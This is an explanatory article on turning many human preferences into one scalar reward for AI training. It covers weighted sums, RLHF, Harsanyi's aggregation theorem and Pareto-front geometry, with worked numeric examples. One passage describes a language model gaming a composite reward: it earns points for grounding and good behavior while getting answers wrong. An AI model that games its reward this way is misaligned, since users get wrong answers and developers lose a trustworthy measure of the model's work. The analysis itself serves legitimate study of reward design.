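# Combining many human preferences into one reward function, and how weighted sums fail

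## What is combined, and why training asks for one number

In AI training, preference aggregation combines many scores into one. The developers of an assistant want it to be accurate, quick and careful with private data, and its users disagree about how much each of these matters. But standard training adjusts the system to maximize a single number, the scalar reward, so someone has to choose a rule for combining the scores. The usual choice is a weighted sum, or linear scalarization, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results.

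### Policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning by trial and error. The system learns a policy, the rule it uses to choose its outputs or actions. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of those numbers.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. It can turn the heater on or off and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, the learning algorithm raises the probability of the choices that brought more reward, until the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

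The thermostat has one aim. If the owner also wants a low heating bill, every policy has two scores, and "more reward" has no clear meaning when one policy does better than another on comfort but worse on cost.

### Three policies and a table

A company might have to choose among three policies for an assistant. It wants usefulness, speed and privacy, and scores each of these objectives separately.

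| Policy | Usefulness | Speed | Privacy | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 9 | 0 | 19 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Guarded | 1 | 2 | 10 | 13 |

A policy's three scores, listed in order and not yet combined, form its score vector. Score vectors often don't settle which policy is better. For example, Fast beats Guarded on usefulness and speed but loses on privacy. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that such vectors give only a partial ordering, so nobody can identify the best policy without further information about priorities.

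The vectors alone can rule out some options. A policy with scores of (4, 3, 4) would lose to Balanced, which matches it on usefulness and privacy and beats it on speed. An option is Pareto-optimal when no other option is better on one score without being worse on another. All three policies in the table are Pareto-optimal, so this test doesn't help the company choose among them.

A weighted sum does choose. For scores r₁ to rₖ and weights w₁ to wₖ, the reward is

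R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Each weight fixes how much one unit of its score adds to the total. With a weight of 1 on everything, Fast wins with 19 points, against 13 for Guarded and 12 for Balanced, despite scoring 0 on privacy. (Weights of one third each, which add up to 1, give the same order.) Compared with Guarded, Fast gains 9 points of usefulness and 7 of speed and loses 10 of privacy, but the total shows only the net gain of 6. Offsetting a loss on one objective with gains on others is called compensation, and a plain sum puts no limit on it. If Fast scored −5 on privacy, it would still beat Guarded, 14 to 13. If the company raises the weight on privacy to 2, Guarded wins with 23 points, against 19 for Fast and 16 for Balanced.

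Rewards for language models have the same structure. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for these models, describes a reward that gives correctness a weight of 1, adds points for grounding the answer, and subtracts penalties for cost, redundancy and bad actions. The guide points out that a model can score well on this reward without being a good agent. The model collects the grounding points even when its answer is wrong. Since points for good behavior are often easier to earn than the point for a correct answer, the model can get more answers wrong and make up the lost points through good behavior.

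### Why engineers add

A learning algorithm needs a way to rank any two outcomes so that it can make the better one more likely, and giving each outcome a single number provides that ranking. In a large model, the parameters of a neural network determine the policy, and each training step shifts them in the direction that should raise the reward. Several rewards can give several directions, which may conflict. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) writes the task for language models as a separate maximization problem for each reward, notes that in general no single policy solves them all, and calls the weighted sum the dominant practical workaround.

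Addition also has a technical advantage that most other rules lack. Many systems collect rewards over a long series of steps, and standard algorithms rely on the final result being the plain sum of those rewards. With a weighted sum, an engineer can weight the scores at every step and then add up the steps, or add up the steps and then weight the totals, and get the same number. So, as Roijers and colleagues show, anyone who knows the weights can apply them to each reward as it arrives and use ordinary single-reward methods unchanged. Taking the lowest score instead would break this property. Two steps with scores of (0, 3) and (3, 0) each have a lowest score of 0, which adds up to 0, but their combined scores are (3, 3), and the lowest of those is 3.

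The weights usually come from trial and error. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers set them for a water reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. They assign a large penalty to floods, a reward to power output and a penalty to each period in which farmers are short of water. They then train the system, watch what it does, and adjust the numbers until the behavior looks acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this makes engineers guess at someone else's preferences, in this case a government's.

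They also object that a total is hard to question afterwards. Suppose a household robot smashes a vase and its owner asks why it did not swerve. A system with one score can report only that swerving would have lowered that score by, say, 3.451. A system with separate scores could report that swerving would have removed nearly all the risk to the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner could then dispute either the estimates or the priorities.

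Some researchers hold that a scalar is enough in principle. The reward hypothesis, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is the claim that all goals amount to maximizing the expected sum of one scalar reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a set of preferences for this to hold. They arrived at five axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
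- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing both options with the same chance of some third thing does not reverse the preference.
- Continuity: for any middling option there is a gamble between a better and a worse one that is just as good.
- A condition on time: putting the same extra step in front of two histories scales the strength of preference between them by a fixed factor, which depends only on that step.

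A scalar reward can represent preferences if and only if they meet all five conditions. The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for rational choice under risk.

Completeness and continuity are especially likely to fail when objectives compete. Someone who cannot rank justice against mercy violates completeness, because they have no preference between the two, not even indifference. Continuity fails when someone would not accept even a tiny risk to safety for any gain in speed, because no gamble between the two would break even. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out more generally that stating a goal as a reward excludes incomparable and incommensurable values from the start. This matters if people really hold such values, but not if they only find the trade-offs unpleasant to think about, and mathematics cannot determine which is true.

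A narrower dispute concerns the sum. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton argued in 2021 that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues agree but argue that a linear weighting limits which solutions a system can find. They add that a system that has learned from separate scores can adapt almost immediately when priorities change, while one that has seen only the total lacks the information to do so.

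### Rewards learned from people

Nobody has a gauge for a good answer. For qualities such as helpfulness, developers therefore learn the reward from human judgments, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps:

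1. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. The team used the rankings to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. (The fit uses the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference of their hidden scores.)
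3. The team trained the language model by reinforcement learning to score well with the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of the first step.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert places it between training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Developers also add different kinds of reward together. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) cites the Chinese language model Kimi k1.5, whose reward combined checkable results, learned reward models and an explicitly weighted term for length.

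In the InstructGPT recipe, labelers follow instructions but weigh qualities such as helpfulness and honesty in their heads, and no one writes down the weights. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness when they collected training data, then changed the weighting by asking labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and for most comparisons the team asked only one of them.

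### Three problems with one formula

The numbers in the table can describe three quite different situations, and the weighted sum means something different in each.

In the simplest case, the columns are one person's aims. The person who gives up the privacy also gets the speed, and a weight records a trade that this person would accept. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. The main difficulty is finding the weights. Roijers and colleagues note that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that a reward function can capture even one person's values, outside narrow tasks where people are willing to put everything on one scale.

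Now let the columns be three people, or stakeholders. Una cares about usefulness, Sam about speed and Pia about privacy, and each number is a utility, a measure of how good the policy is for that person. Fast gives Una 10, Sam 9 and Pia nothing. The total is still 19 and Fast still wins, but the word "compensation" is now misleading, because Una and Sam gain while Pia loses. The reservoir also benefits some people at the expense of others. Farmers downstream want water stored for the irrigation season, but storing it raises the risk of floods for people on the shore.

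The kind of preference the numbers express also matters when there are several people. An ordinal preference is only a ranking. Una and Sam both rank Fast first, Balanced second and Guarded last, and Pia ranks them in reverse. A cardinal preference also includes how much better one option is than another. A majority vote needs only the rankings, and Fast wins it by two to one. A weighted sum needs cardinal numbers, and its result depends on their scale. Doubling every number in Pia's column leaves her ranking the same, but Guarded now wins by 23 to 19.

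RLHF mostly starts from ordinal data. Lambert reports that even when labelers rate the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, developers keep only which response won when they train the reward model. Rankings can also be combined in ways other than addition. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, describes several voting rules and notes that they can produce different winners from the same ballots, so choosing a rule is a value judgment.

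The table can also describe uncertainty about a single user. Suppose the assistant does not know whether she cares about usefulness, speed or privacy. Each column is then her utility under one guess, and the weights are probabilities. With weights of one third each, the expected utilities are about 6.3 for Fast, 4.3 for Guarded and 4 for Balanced. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory supports using a weighted sum here, since it defines the utility of a gamble as the probability-weighted sum of the utilities of its outcomes. But their theorem concerns uncertainty about what will happen. Applying it to uncertainty about what someone wants also requires assuming that the three columns share a scale.

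The practical difference is that asking can resolve uncertainty. If the assistant asks the user what she cares about, two of the columns drop out, but asking Una, Sam and Pia won't eliminate any. Yet standard reward modeling treats the second situation as if it were the third. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that fitting one reward model to many annotators treats them as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. When the annotators want different things, the fitting procedure settles their disagreement in a way nobody chose.

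Ouyang and colleagues conceded that no one can train a system "aligned to everyone's preferences at once", or one whose trade-offs everyone would endorse. The remaining questions are which rule should turn a table like this one into a single number, and what is lost under each rule.

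## The argument for adding preferences up

Adding preferences up suits the algorithms, but the best argument that it ranks outcomes well comes from welfare economics. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if a group chooses consistently under risk, and is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, it must rank its options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

### Harsanyi's theorem

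The theorem is about gambles, since a choice rarely guarantees one outcome. It has three premises:

- Each person's preferences among gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, so a gamble is worth its expected utility to that person.
- The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- If every person is indifferent between two gambles, the group is indifferent too. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

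It follows that the group's utility for any option x is

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c

where uᵢ is the utility of person i, wᵢ is that person's weight, and c is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

None of the premises involves adding. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) show where it comes from with an example in which two people are given fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each person's utility can be scaled from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. The group's utility is 0 if both get coconuts and 1 if both get bananas. The problem is to find the group's utility if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

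1. Imagine two coin tosses. In the shared toss, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives them a coconut each. In the split toss, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry.
2. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both tosses, so she is indifferent between them. Bob is indifferent for the same reason. By Pareto indifference, so is the group.
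3. The group maximizes expected utility, so the two tosses must have the same expected utility. Since a coconut each counts as 0, the utility of "apple and strawberry" equals the utility of "apple and coconut" plus the utility of "coconut and strawberry".
4. Suppose Ann would accept a 60% chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise, in place of the apple. If Bob gets a coconut regardless, he doesn't mind which she takes, so the group is indifferent. "Apple and coconut" is therefore worth 0.6 times "banana and coconut". The same reasoning works for Bob's strawberry.

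Ann's weight is the group's utility for giving her a banana and Bob a coconut, and Bob's weight is the group's utility for the reverse. If Ann's weight is 0.7 and Bob's is 0.3, and Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6 and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.5, then the group's utility for giving Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57.

The argument relies most heavily on step 2, which an egalitarian may well reject. The shared toss gives a coconut to both Ann and Bob or to neither, while the split toss always gives one to exactly one of them. Pareto indifference treats the two tosses as equally good because each person's odds are the same in both. Greaves acknowledges in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject premises of this kind.

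Harsanyi's original premises allow negative weights. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), Silviu Pitis keeps Pareto indifference to allow such weights, because if everyone except a sociopath is indifferent, the group may want the opposite of what the sociopath wants. One can rule out negative weights by adding the premise that the group prefers an option whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative.

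The fruit proof also assumes that any outcome for Ann can go with any outcome for Bob. The company's three policies don't meet this assumption, because none of them gives Una what she gets from Fast and Pia what she gets from Guarded. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the theorem still holds without the assumption, but the proof is harder and more than one set of weights may fit. Pareto indifference need not hold exactly either. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), if a group is only approximately indifferent when all its members are indifferent, its utility function is still approximately a weighted sum.

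The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to AI by putting an AI system in the place of the group. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer.) If the system satisfies axioms much like Harsanyi's, it maximizes the expected value of a weighted sum of people's utilities.

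### Which weights, and utilities of what

Harsanyi proved that weights exist, but his premises don't determine them. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility has no natural unit. Doubling Pia's numbers makes Guarded win but doesn't change her preferences, even among gambles, so both results are compatible with the theorem. Choosing between them requires comparing the strength of Pia's preferences with the strength of Una's and Sam's, and the theorem provides no way to do that.

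Further axioms can fix the weights. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) derives a rule that scores each person's worst option 0 and best option 1, then adds the scores without further weighting. But someone still has to decide whether "worst" and "best" refer to the options now available or to every option anyone might face.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures which gambles a person would accept, and Harsanyi gave no reason to think it also measures how well off the person is. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people's utilities then add up to about 4.5 if each has five units of well-being, but only about 3.2 if one has ten and the other has none. Total well-being is the same in both cases, but the sum of utilities favors the equal split. So someone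 can accept the theorem and still reject utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest total well-being.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point but argue that the theorem still has an important consequence. With square-root utilities, each person would turn down a 50-50 bet that would either double their well-being or reduce it to zero. The same curve makes the group averse to inequality. A group that satisfies the premises therefore can't choose its attitude to inequality separately from its members' attitudes to risk.

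Harsanyi dismissed the objection, replying that Sen would evaluate policies with the same sum and merely refuse to call the utilities "welfare", which he described as an elaborate "camouflage operation". Greaves offers a better defense. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" had no definite numerical meaning. People could say that one life was better than another without settling what made one improvement twice as large as another. If she is right, Harsanyi was free to supply that meaning, and Sen had no independent measure of well-being with which to contradict him.

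That may rescue utilitarianism, but it doesn't help a developer whose scores don't come from choices between lotteries. The contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers compared finished answers, not lotteries over them. The scores a reward model fits to such rankings aren't the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem, so the theorem alone can't justify adding them up.

### The value of a fair coin

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise that a group must obey the independence axiom. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) sets out his example. A government has one indivisible good to give to either of two identical people, A and B. Since it is indifferent between giving the good to A and giving it to B, independence requires it to be indifferent between giving it to A outright and tossing a coin for it. Many people would say the toss is better because it gives B a fair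 chance.

The same thing happens with the three policies if the company sets Pia's weight at 1.6. Fast and Guarded then tie at 19 points. A coin toss between them also has an expected score of 19, so giving Pia an even chance of 10 instead of a certain 0 does not raise the weighted sum.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that lotteries do not make an allocation fairer. Even if they did, he added, an official lottery would be superfluous, because the "great biological lottery produced by nature" has already given everyone a chance through accidents of birth and life history. One of his examples is a policy of using genetic engineering to reshuffle genes among people at random, which anyone who valued lotteries would seem to have reason to support. A related worry is that the government would never stop tossing, because if a toss is better than simply giving the good to A, the government has the same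 reason to toss again once A has won.

Epstein and Segal answer that A and B no longer have equal claims after a fair toss, so there is no reason to repeat it. Similarly, if natural chance has already served as the coin toss, another toss may not improve matters. They replace independence with weaker axioms that favor randomizing between equally good options when people disagree about them. Under these axioms, the group's welfare is a quadratic function of people's utilities. One example is the product of two people's utilities, which, for a given total, is larger when the utilities are closer together.

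Their alternative has a drawback, which they illustrate with two people who share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, the first unit of money is worth 2, and the second adds 1. If the group maximizes the product of the two expected utilities, its best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. But if it applies the same formula again after the toss, sticking to the plan gives 12 × 2 = 24, while giving all the money to the loser gives 10 × 3 = 30, so the group abandons its plan. To avoid this, it has to revise the formula to account for the chance the loser had. Valuing fair procedures therefore requires keeping track of past chances, because a reward that depends only on the present situation is the same whether someone won a fair toss or was simply given the prize.

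### Different forecasts and different patience

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. Peitler and Schlag cite a result by the economist Philippe Mongin that when people's beliefs differ as well as their tastes, the group generally can't both respect unanimous preferences and maximize expected utility under beliefs of its own.

Suppose Pia thinks there is an 80% chance of a data breach this year, and Una thinks there is a 20% chance. They are deciding whose priorities the assistant will follow next year. They could toss a coin, or they could agree to follow Pia's priorities if there is a breach and Una's if there isn't. Each thinks she has an 80% chance of getting her way under the second arrangement, so both prefer it to the coin.

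A policy is Pareto-optimal by people's own forecasts only if it takes up every such bargain. To do this, it multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what then happened. Suppose Pia and Una start with equal weights, and Pia gives a breach a probability of 0.8 while Una gives it 0.2. A breach then leaves Pia with four times Una's weight, and a year without one leaves Una with four times Pia's. Andrew Critch, and later Nishant Desai, Critch and Stuart Russell, derived this shift for systems that serve several people over time. Both women welcome it in advance, but whoever forecasts badly keeps losing influence, even though her needs haven't changed.

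One way to avoid this problem is to stop deferring to people's forecasts. Greaves cites Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont's argument that individuals are sovereign over their tastes but that their empirical beliefs don't deserve the same deference. An AI system could then apply its own probabilities to everyone's utilities, which would restore a sum with fixed weights. But the system would sometimes override a bargain that everyone wants.

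Differences in patience can make a group reverse its own plans, even when nobody disagrees about the facts. Most reinforcement learning discounts the future, multiplying a reward by a fixed factor for each step of delay. Suppose Una's factor is 0.9, Sam's is 0.5, and their weights are equal. One option gives Una 10 points now and another gives Sam 12 points now, so Sam's option has the higher sum. If both options come one step later, Una's is worth 9 and Sam's is worth 6, so Una's has the higher sum. The group therefore plans today to choose Una's option tomorrow, but if it weighs the two of them equally again tomorrow, it will choose Sam's.

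Una and Sam are each consistent over time, but the sum of their preferences isn't. It breaks the last of the five conditions that Bowling and colleagues identified for a scalar reward, because delay doesn't scale the group's preferences by one fixed factor. The group can stick to its original plan only if the weights on Una's and Sam's preferences drift apart. After five steps, Una counts about 19 times as much as Sam. The reward then depends on elapsed time as well as on the situation and action, so an ordinary reward function, which leaves out time, can't represent the group. The term "non-Markovian" in Pitis's title refers to this problem, and it means that the present situation and action don't determine the reward. Engineers can fix the function by adding a clock to what the system observes, but the system will soon act almost entirely for Una.

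### How reviewers combine criteria

Harsanyi's theorem is about how a group should combine its members' preferences. Whether one person weighs several criteria by adding them up is a separate, empirical question. It matters to anyone who builds a reward from separate scores for qualities such as correctness and brevity.

In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) studied 75,859 reviews of 19,494 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers rated each paper from 1 to 4 on presentation, soundness and contribution, and gave it an overall rating from 0 to 10 in steps of two. Kitch and Shah looked for the function that best predicts the overall rating from the three criteria. They assumed only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the rating, and added an adjustable penalty for departing from a weighted sum. The penalty ranged from zero,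 which allowed any function that met this assumption, to infinite, which forced the function to be linear.

The linear function had a larger error on reviews held back from the fitting than the functions fitted with any other penalty tested, and using no penalty worked best. The criteria also interacted. One extra point on a criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 when the other two scores were 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4. A weighted sum has to give an extra point the same value in both cases.

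This is good evidence against a linear formula for the ratings, but weaker evidence that reviewers don't add up the criteria. The same interaction would appear if reviewers added them up and then used the upper part of the 0–10 scale more freely. In that case, a weighted sum would still put the papers in the right order, even though it predicted their ratings badly. The pattern also varies with the data. When Kitch and Shah plotted ratings against presentation in a smaller set of reviews from ICLR 2024, the human reviewers' curves were close to straight.

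Hotel ratings on Tripadvisor curve in the opposite direction. One very bad aspect of a stay lowers the overall rating a lot, while excellent service or location adds little to an otherwise average stay. Kitch and Shah's flexible method predicted these ratings only 8% to 12% better than a linear model, because much of the variation was noise that no function of the criteria could explain. After they subtracted an estimate of that noise, the flexible method's error was 54% to 69% lower than the linear model's. A linear model can therefore predict ratings fairly well and still get the trade-offs behind them wrong. This matters for a reward function because training pushes a system toward whatever the function overvalues.

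### One number or several

The reviewers each gave a paper a single overall rating, but a weighted sum did not describe that rating well. So whether one number is enough is a separate question from whether that number should be a weighted sum. "Reward is enough", a 2021 paper by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, started a dispute that mixes the two questions.

"Reward is enough" proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximize reward. In one of its examples, a system earns a point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn to classify pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and even build a corporation. The paper's best argument against treating multiple objectives as a separate problem is that a method for one special case usually doesn't carry over to others, while a solution to the general problem of maximizing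 reward would cover them all. Sutton, who co-wrote the paper, had put it more bluntly in 2015 after a talk on the subject, saying "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Harsanyi's theorem gives this position some support, since a group that satisfies his premises ends up with one utility function.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley responded in a forum post that accompanied "Scalar reward is not enough". The pebble collector reminded them of the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a machine with one harmless-sounding goal sacrifices everything else to it. In response to the argument about generality, they said that the multi-objective problem is the more general one, because a method for any number of objectives also covers the case of one.

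Their strongest argument is that a single total can give a system little to learn from until a task ends. Suppose a user wants as much usefulness as possible, provided that privacy reaches a certain level by the end of the task. The privacy score may pass that level and then fall below it, so nobody can calculate the correct reward until the task is over. A system trained on a single number then receives zero at every step before the last. Vamplew and colleagues would instead give the system the separate scores and a function that describes the user's priorities, and let it combine them. They concede that this generally takes more computation, especially with many objectives, and that the algorithms are less mature.

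Their proposal still produces a single ranking, so the two sides differ mainly over when to combine the scores. If the weights are known and will never change, and a weighted sum is the right rule, combining the scores in advance doesn't change the final ranking. But Pia and Una's weights change after a breach, and Una and Sam's change with every step, so a total calculated with the original weights would be wrong in both cases.

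Vamplew and colleagues see another limit in linear weighting, which remains even when priorities are fixed. In some environments, no set of weights will select the policy that strikes the best compromise.

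## Compromises that no set of weights will choose

Balanced, the policy with 4 points on everything, is one of these compromises. It came last both with equal weights and when privacy counted double, and it loses with any other non-negative weights. Yet it is Pareto-optimal among the three policies, and a company might well want it because it is the only one that does not do badly on anything.

### Lines, planes and dents

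The reason is easiest to see with two scores. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models*, gives an example with three actions that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). If each action is plotted as a point (x, y), all points with the same weighted total c lie on a straight line, w₁x + w₂y = c. Changing c shifts the line without changing its slope, which depends on the ratio of the weights. Maximizing the weighted sum means sliding the line outward to the last point it touches. With weights of one half each, that point is (0.6, 0.6), which has a total of 0.6, while the other two have totals of 0.5.

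If the third action's scores drop to (0.4, 0.4), it is still Pareto-optimal, because each of the other actions is worse on one score. But it now lies below the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so a line sliding outward always passes it before reaching the last point. If the weights add up to 1, the third action always totals 0.4, while one of the other actions totals at least 0.5, because the larger weight is at least 0.5.

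With three scores, the parallel lines become parallel planes. Engineers call the set of best available trade-offs the Pareto front, and they often try to map it by optimizing a weighted sum many times with different weights. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) explains geometrically why this finds points on every part of the front only if the front has no dents. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) notes that if the whole front curves inward, the method finds only the endpoints.

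Balanced lies in a dent. The proof compares it with the point halfway between Fast and Guarded, which is (5.5, 5.5, 5).

1. The halfway point is higher than Balanced on all three scores, so its weighted total is higher too, provided that no weight is negative and at least one is positive.
2. The halfway point's total is the average of Fast's total and Guarded's total.
3. An average can't exceed the larger of two numbers, so either Fast or Guarded has a total at least as high as the halfway point's, and therefore higher than Balanced's.

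At a privacy weight of 1.6, Fast and Guarded tie at 19 points and Balanced gets 14.4. If Balanced scored 6 on everything instead of 4, it would win with 21.6.

Neussel and Stein (2026) state the general test in *On supportedness-promoting image space transformations in multiobjective optimization*. If some mixture of the other Pareto-optimal options beats an option on every score, no weights will select that option; otherwise, some weights will. The test assumes a technical condition that any finite list of options meets.

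Whether an option lies in a dent also depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose the company adds up the square roots of the scores, with a weight of 1.2 on privacy. Balanced then wins with 6.4 points, against about 6.2 each for Fast and Guarded. Neussel and Stein prove that a smooth transformation preserves every option the weights could already select if and only if it curves in one direction. When scores are maximized, the curve must flatten as the score rises, as the square root does. So a developer who calls Balanced unreachable is assuming that going from 0 to 4 on privacy is worth exactly as much as going from 6 to 10.

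### Tossing a coin between policies

The company could produce the halfway point by tossing a coin for each request and using Fast on heads and Guarded on tails. The average scores would be (5.5, 5.5, 5). If coin tosses are an option and only average scores matter, Balanced is no longer Pareto-optimal, and the weighted sum correctly excludes it.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this reply for tasks with a finite number of situations and actions, and for policies that choose each action with a fixed probability in each situation. They showed that the average scores these policies can achieve form a convex set, which means that if two points are achievable, so is every point on the straight line between them. Every Pareto-optimal point therefore has the highest weighted total for some set of non-negative weights. For more than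 a decade, researchers had believed that the set was irregular, which was the main reason for thinking that weighted sums miss good policies. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, describe the set as a solid with flat faces, where each corner corresponds to a policy that does not randomize.

The flat faces limit the theorem's practical use. Weights that select a point in the middle of a face also select every other point on it. With a privacy weight of 1.6, for instance, every mixture of Fast and Guarded has the same total as Fast alone, so a company that wants an even mixture can't specify it by setting weights. Lu and colleagues add that most reinforcement learning algorithms favor policies that don't randomize, which excludes almost all the Pareto-optimal ones.

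### Average scores and single outcomes

The mixture's average privacy score is 5, but half of the requests get 10 and half get 0. A weighted sum can't reflect this split. With equal weights, the mixture totals 16 whether the company averages the scores and then adds them (5.5 + 5.5 + 5) or adds them and then averages the totals (19 and 13).

*AETDICE* (2026), a paper on rules other than weighted sums, explains that with such rules the order usually does matter, which gives two different goals. The scalarized expected return averages each score first and then applies the rule to the averages. The expected scalarized return applies the rule to each outcome and then averages the results. If the rule is to take the lowest score, the two goals give opposite verdicts on the coin toss:

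| Measure | Balanced | Coin toss between Fast and Guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights, in either order | 12 | 16 |
| Lowest of the average scores | 4 | 5 |
| Average of the lowest scores | 4 | 0.5 |

A developer who cares about single outcomes also has to decide what counts as a single outcome. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes applying the rule to a complete run of the system from applying it at every step, which treats each step as a separate trade-off. Suppose a user makes thousands of requests a year and the company tosses a coin for each. If an outcome is a whole year, nearly every year averages close to (5.5, 5.5, 5) per request, so the toss looks almost as good as its average. If an outcome is a single request, half of the outcomes have no privacy. If the company instead tosses the coin once and keeps the result all year, the averages are the same, but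 the user has an even chance of a year without privacy.

Averages are the right measure when good and bad results fall on the same person and offset each other, as with waiting times over many requests. They mislead when later gains can't undo a harm, such as a leaked medical record, or when the results fall on different people. If the company tosses a coin for each user, half of the users have no privacy, and the others' perfect scores don't help them.

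A better defense of averages is available if the scores are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which already include each person's attitude to risk. Pia's 5 for the toss and 4 for Balanced then mean she would choose the toss, knowing she might end up with nothing. Una and Sam would choose it too, so a company that insisted on Balanced would be overruling everyone. An egalitarian could still object that either result of the toss leaves someone with 1 point or less, while Balanced gives everyone at least 4. Diamond's coin toss doesn't settle this, because his good was indivisible, so there was no middle option to compare with the toss. Like Harsanyi's theorem, this defense doesn't cover most scores in AI training, because they don't come from choices between gambles.

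### Why weights are hard to steer by

Even where averages are the right measure, it is hard to get a particular compromise by adjusting weights. If the other two weights stay at 1, Fast wins at every privacy weight below 1.6 and Guarded wins at every weight above it. Raising the weight from 0 to 1.59 does not change the winner, but raising it from 1.59 to 1.61 cuts usefulness from 10 to 1 and lifts privacy from 0 to 10. Geometrically, the plane touches the same corner as it tilts, until it lies flat against a face and then moves to another corner.

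Lu and colleagues smooth out these jumps by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities over the available actions. The bonus rounds off the flat faces, so each set of weights has a single best point, and that point moves gradually as the weights change. In the running example, with a bonus of one point per unit of entropy (using natural logarithms), raising the privacy weight from 1.55 to 1.65 would lower Fast's share of requests from about 62% to about 38%, instead of from 100% to 0. On four simulated robots that learned to move, the method scored higher than earlier weighted-sum methods and gave more consistent results. In a separate test on one robot, too large a bonus lowered the final score. The method doesn't help anyone who objects to the coin toss itself, because its intermediate policies are still mixtures.

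On a front that curves smoothly outward, the chosen policy moves gradually without a bonus, but not evenly. Suppose a company can choose any speed x from 0 to 10, and the best privacy score available at that speed is 10 − x²/10. It puts a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on privacy. The best point is where the line of equal totals has the same slope as the front, which gives x = 5w/(1 − w), up to the maximum of 10. Six evenly spaced weights then give these results:

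| Weight on speed | Speed | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 9.8 |
| 0.4 | 3.3 | 8.9 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |

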